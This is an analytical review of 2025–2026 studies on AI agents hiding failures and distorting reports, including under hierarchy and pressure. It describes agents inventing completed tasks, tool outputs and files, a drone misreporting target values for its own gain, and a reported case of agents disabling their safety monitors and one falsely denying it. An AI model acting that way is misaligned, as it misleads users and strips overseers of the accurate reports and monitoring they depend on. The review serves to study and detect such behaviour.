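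All the tasks were impossible as set, so the figures show how often agents hide a failure, not how often their reports are false. Suppose 2 per cent of ordinary jobs run into a broken tool and an agent hides 60 per cent of those failures. About 1.2 per cent of its reports of success are then false, too few for most users to notice. But a project that depends on 50 such jobs has about a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one hidden failure.

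### Models from 2026

Newer models vary just as widely. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email, shopping and payments. Each task put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure. Two resemble a boss's power. An authority directive invokes an obligation to an organisation, and a self-preservation notice threatens the agent's future eligibility for work. The other four are a corrupted file, a limit on checking, a sponsor's preferred option and a user's mistaken belief.

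Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deceptive reports. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had few, and Claude Opus 5 had none in the runs the automated judge could decide. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and told the user it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX made up tool outputs and reference numbers for Amazon returns that had never gone through.

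The two benchmarks set different tasks, so these results can't show how much agents have improved since 2025. They do show that language models don't inevitably make false reports at a high rate. Training aimed at the problem may help, but the benefit can be narrow. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 against deception, and in Guo and colleagues' study it always disclosed that a file didn't exist online, but in 72.5 per cent of tasks it failed to disclose a missing download tool.

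*AgentDecept* pairs every task with a version that has the same goal but no pressure, so it could show whether threats or orders from an authority increase deception. It varies the kind of pressure but not how much power the source has, so it would provide only indirect evidence on whether deception increases as the power gap grows. *DecepEval* (2026), another benchmark of false reports by agents, includes a task in which an editor warns that missing a deadline means failure and possible replacement. Comparing that threat with milder and harsher ones would test this more directly.

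### Is power the explanation?

Guo and colleagues compare their agents to employees who hide problems to look good or avoid punishment. But they never varied the user's power, and no agent reported to an equal or a subordinate. Their study therefore supports only the claim that agents sometimes hide problems from users, not that they hide more as the power gap grows. At least three explanations for the hiding don't involve the user's power.

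The simplest explanation for an agent reporting success after a failure is error. A failed tool call may appear as one short line among many, and the agent may carry on as if the call had worked. Guo and colleagues think this contributes. It can't explain every case, because some agents' logs recorded the failure. One log contained the line "Dose found: None", after which the agent gave a specific dose of the drug Xarelto. Careless agents should also sometimes report failure after succeeding, but a benchmark of impossible tasks can't detect that.

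Another possible explanation is that agents are agreeing with the user. A person who asks for a summary of a file presumably expects the file to exist, and agents might act as if it does, much as Prendergast's yes-men match the boss's opinion. However, when the researchers removed hints about what a file contained, agents invented files about as often as before. A better test would have some users say they expect the download to fail. If agreement is the main cause, agents should admit failure to those users more readily.

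Guo and colleagues' other explanation is that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete more than answers that are true. Suppose that during training a grader gives a score of 1 to a report of success and *r* to an honest admission of failure. The grader catches an invented success with probability *q* and then gives it −*m*. Inventing a success earns more on average if

(1 − *q*) − *qm* > *r*.

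Suppose an invented result scores 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it. If an honest report of failure also scores 0, inventing scores higher on average unless the grader catches every case. If the honest report scores 0.5, inventing scores higher on average only when the grader catches fewer than half. In this simple model, honesty depends on how well the grader checks and on the relative sizes of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten changes nothing.

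An example from *AgentDecept* shows that a grader can reward the wrong behaviour. A user wanted an agent to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, sent it to the friend, and told the user it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task.

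The agents' response to a request for honesty also fits the training explanation better than fear. The researchers told three models not to guess or simulate results and to report any problem. Hidden failures fell from 63.8 to 25 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 83.3 to 50 per cent for Kimi-k2, and from 77.5 to 30 per cent for GLM-4.5. Guo and colleagues call the reductions limited, which seems harsh for a few sentences of instruction, though a user who adds them would still miss between a quarter and a half of the failures. The instruction offered no protection from punishment, so the agents that hid fewer failures can't have needed it.

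### Senior and junior agents

Companies increasingly use teams of agents in which some supervise others. A researcher can give two copies of the same model different ranks and change nothing else, which is impossible with people. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had pairs of agents rate how positive a film review was. Each agent then saw its partner's rating and could revise its own. With two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, the share of trials in which an agent moved towards its partner's rating depended on rank:

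| What the prompt called the agent | Moved towards its partner |
|---|---|
| Senior expert and team leader | 24% |
| Equal | 43% and 44% |
| Junior trainee | 59% |

This result supports the direction claim for deference. Someone who asks a junior agent for a second opinion on a senior agent's work will too often get the senior agent's opinion back. But the experiment can't show whether the junior agent changed its mind or still "believed" its first rating and misreported it. The experiment also had only one size of rank gap, so it doesn't test the graded claim.

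The agents may just have been following instructions. In a pilot, Barkett described the partners' credentials without saying who was in charge, and the partners differed by only 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The larger effect appeared when the agents were told whose judgement took precedence. Rank also did not override ability. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was the senior partner and GPT-4.1 nano the junior, both gave way in about three-quarters of trials, as they did when they were told they were equals.

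A much weaker cue had a much larger effect in a medical example. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) passed a patient's case along a chain of five agents. The second recommended the correct treatment under clinical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, recommended a wrong one. The last two were an auditor and a summariser. When their prompts didn't present the clinician as an authority, the final plan was right in all ten runs. When their prompts stressed the clinician's experience, it was wrong in all ten, even though the prompts also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken.

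Chance can't explain a switch from none to ten, but ten runs of one set-up don't show how common the problem is. The clinician had no power to punish anyone or block the plan. A reputation for experience is a reason to trust someone as well as a source of status, so the result concerns misplaced trust more than fear. The harm to the person who reads the summary is the same either way, because the final plan went against an agent further down the chain that had the right answer.

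Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a toolkit that researchers could use to test whether reports become less truthful as the power gap grows. It simulates company workflows and lets them vary the agents' authority and incentives while keeping the underlying risk the same. One risk it covers is that a reviewer gives too much weight to authority. A reviewing agent could receive the same wrong conclusion from a colleague in one run and from a boss who sets its budget in another. If power over the reviewer matters, the reviewer should accept the mistake more often from the boss, and increasingly so as the boss's powers grow.

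Even that test would have an important limitation, because the boss's power would exist only as a sentence in a prompt and the reviewer would lose nothing if the fictional boss cut its budget. People who imagine a threatening boss in a questionnaire also have nothing to lose, but they can draw on memories of real bosses.

### The power to demand a rewrite

A manager agent can have real power to reject another agent's work and make that agent redo it. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) isolated this power in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 laptops from product listings and customer reviews. For each laptop, one team's manager could only comment, while the manager of an otherwise identical team could order up to two revisions.

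The second kind of team used 51.5 per cent more tokens, the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for. A panel of five models rated its reports slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 compared with 4.72, and slightly less clear. Two human raters compared 20 of the report pairs and disagreed about which kind was better.

Reports from the teams with a powerful manager contained 53 per cent more hedges, such as "may" and "could", than the other teams' reports. Their first drafts had no more hedges than the other teams' reports, so the writers added the extra ones when revising. Writers told to revise typically kept 88 per cent of the old draft and weakened its claims.

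This looks like the softening that the SNAFU principle predicts, but the researchers' word count can't distinguish evasion from justified doubt when a manager asks "are you sure?" Either way, 85 of the 86 reports correctly repeated every specification in the listing. The manager couldn't punish a writer who ignored an order, so Agachan and colleagues attribute the compliance to the models themselves. The result supports the claim that distortion grows with the power gap, but only for the power to overrule, and only in tone, not accuracy.

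### Pressure in a simulated trading firm

In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a firm with a founder, a manager and two traders, all played by Llama 3.3 70B. In each round, each trader received a private tip that was right 70 per cent of the time, chose whether to share it with the other trader, and then told the manager what position they held. The experiment set pressure at five levels, which should show whether distortion rises step by step. At the lowest level, the founder didn't care which trader was ahead. At the highest, the founder said that whoever came last would lose capital every round.

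In one version of the firm, traders withheld valuable tips in 1.7 per cent of decisions under no pressure and 6.1 per cent under any pressure, but the rate showed no clear trend as the pressure rose. In a second version, where the manager divided the capital according to the traders' reports, pressure made no reliable difference. Traders misreported their positions to the manager in only 23 of 1,200 decisions in the first version and 4 of 1,200 in the second.

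A jump at the first sign of pressure followed by a plateau would count against the graded claim if it appeared in upward reporting, but the withheld tips were meant for a colleague, not a superior. The false positions were upward distortion, but they were too rare to reveal a pattern. The pressure may also have barely reached the traders. In the second version, explicit threats to take away capital appeared in 32 per cent of the founder's private statements but only 0.3 per cent of the manager's messages to the traders, although the phrase list used to find threats missed some.

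The manager's conduct didn't change steadily with pressure either. It had a pot of 2.0 to divide, and the average gap between the traders' shares rose from 0.54 at the lowest level of pressure to 1.09 at the second highest, then fell to 0.74 at the highest. The researchers say they don't claim that the effect grows with the amount of pressure. They advise watching what a manager agent does with money as well as what it writes, because its messages rarely mentioned threats even when it divided the capital very unequally.

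An agent with something to gain can be far less honest, even when it has no superior to fear. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, one drone could see a map of valuable and dangerous squares and had to describe the targets to a second drone. Its instructions ranked the team's score above its own. Of its 128 descriptions, 72 were false. In one round, it reported that a square worth 2 points was worth nothing, then took the square itself. These false reports fit preference divergence much better than the SNAFU principle, because the second drone had no authority over the first.

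### What senior agents leave out

When agents work in layers, the person at the top depends on what the senior agent passes on. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, put eight models in three senior roles: a judge, the chair of a parliamentary inquiry, and a conference chair deciding which research papers to accept. They wrote the material from the lower layers in advance, so they knew exactly what each senior agent had received.

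The judges did well at catching a plain factual error. One lawyer's argument misstated part of the case's history, usually the lower court's decision, and the file contained the correct version. Only 2.9 per cent of rulings repeated the error, although some models may have memorised the real case in training.

The committee chairs did worse. Each inquiry included two witnesses whose main claims each came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a short period. Depending on the model, 20 to 65 per cent of the claims that chairs cited appeared without either limitation. Telling the chairs their duties lowered the average from 47 to 33 per cent. The exact rates are uncertain because three human readers who checked a sample gave estimates from 14 to 85 per cent.

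If a report passed through three such chairs and each independently dropped the limitations 47 per cent of the time, the limitations would remain in the final version in only about 15 per cent of cases. This loss doesn't require fear, since the chairs were the witnesses' superiors and nothing in the task gave them a reason to please the report's readers. A similar omission occurred in the Columbia case, where the spoken summary left out the engineers' uncertainty about the damage.

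When three vague reviews contradicted a paper's real outcome and one detailed review supported it, the conference chairs sided with the three reviewers, who ranked below them, in 20 to 71 per cent of cases. This was partly due to the chairs' own reading of the paper, since chairs who saw no reviews also often disagreed with the real outcome. A senior agent can therefore mislead its user by deferring to its subordinates as well as to its superiors. Xie and colleagues had no comparison group without a hierarchy, so their results don't show that rank caused any of these failures.

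### A false denial and the problem of tests

False reports also occur outside experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch them misbehaving, and that one later denied doing so (CNA, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents weakened the monitoring while carrying out tasks.

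The denial was false, but it may not have been a lie. The agent may have hidden what it did, or it may no longer have had the details of its earlier work and produced a plausible answer instead. Either way, asking an agent whether it has interfered with its monitoring is a poor way to find out. The case supports the existence claim, but it doesn't show whether the cause was fear of a superior or something else.

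Experiments have a different weakness because models may recognise them as tests. This doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it does, experiments can understate how often the model hides failures. Suppose an agent hides 40 per cent of failures when it thinks a job is real and 5 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in four out of five experiments, researchers will measure a rate of 12 per cent.

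The bias could also go the other way, if an agent treats an obviously artificial task as a game in which nobody relies on the answer. Claude Opus 5's clean record in *AgentDecept* is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish how the model reports on ordinary work. Comparing each task with a version without pressure doesn't solve this problem, because both may look like tests to the agent. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by checking reports from jobs that agents did for real users.

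### Checking the record

Such checks are possible because software can log an agent's actions as they happen. Snow, Keil and Wallace had to ask project managers how often they had slanted their reports, and a manager may forget or slant that answer too. An agent's log doesn't depend on what the agent remembers or admits. It also shows omissions, such as a failed download that the agent left out of its report.

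Zhang, Yan and colleagues treat a tool's output as something the agent could know only from the next step, so an agent that reports success before an error appears hasn't hidden the error. This rule settles when the agent knew, which remained an open question for companies that delayed disclosing incidents.

The tools have to keep the log, because GLM 5.3 FlashX's invented tool outputs would fool anyone who read only the agent's own text. Even then, if an agent writes a fake document and opens it, the log will show that it successfully read a file, so an auditor has to trace where the file came from. The OpenAI case shows that agents may also weaken the systems that monitor them, so companies need to store the logs where the agent can't change them.

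Someone also has to read the logs, and companies will leave most of that work to other models, which make mistakes. Xie and colleagues had people check 15 rulings that an automated judge had marked as repeating the planted error, and the majority agreed with only five of the labels. Counting is more reliable, because if an agent says it deleted 40 emails, a simple program can compare that number with the deletions in the log.

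Judgement is harder to audit. In Xie and colleagues' study, the typical committee chair opened every file it was given but left the witnesses' doubts out of its report. A log would show that it had read all the evidence, but someone would have to compare the report with the witnesses' statements to find the omission.
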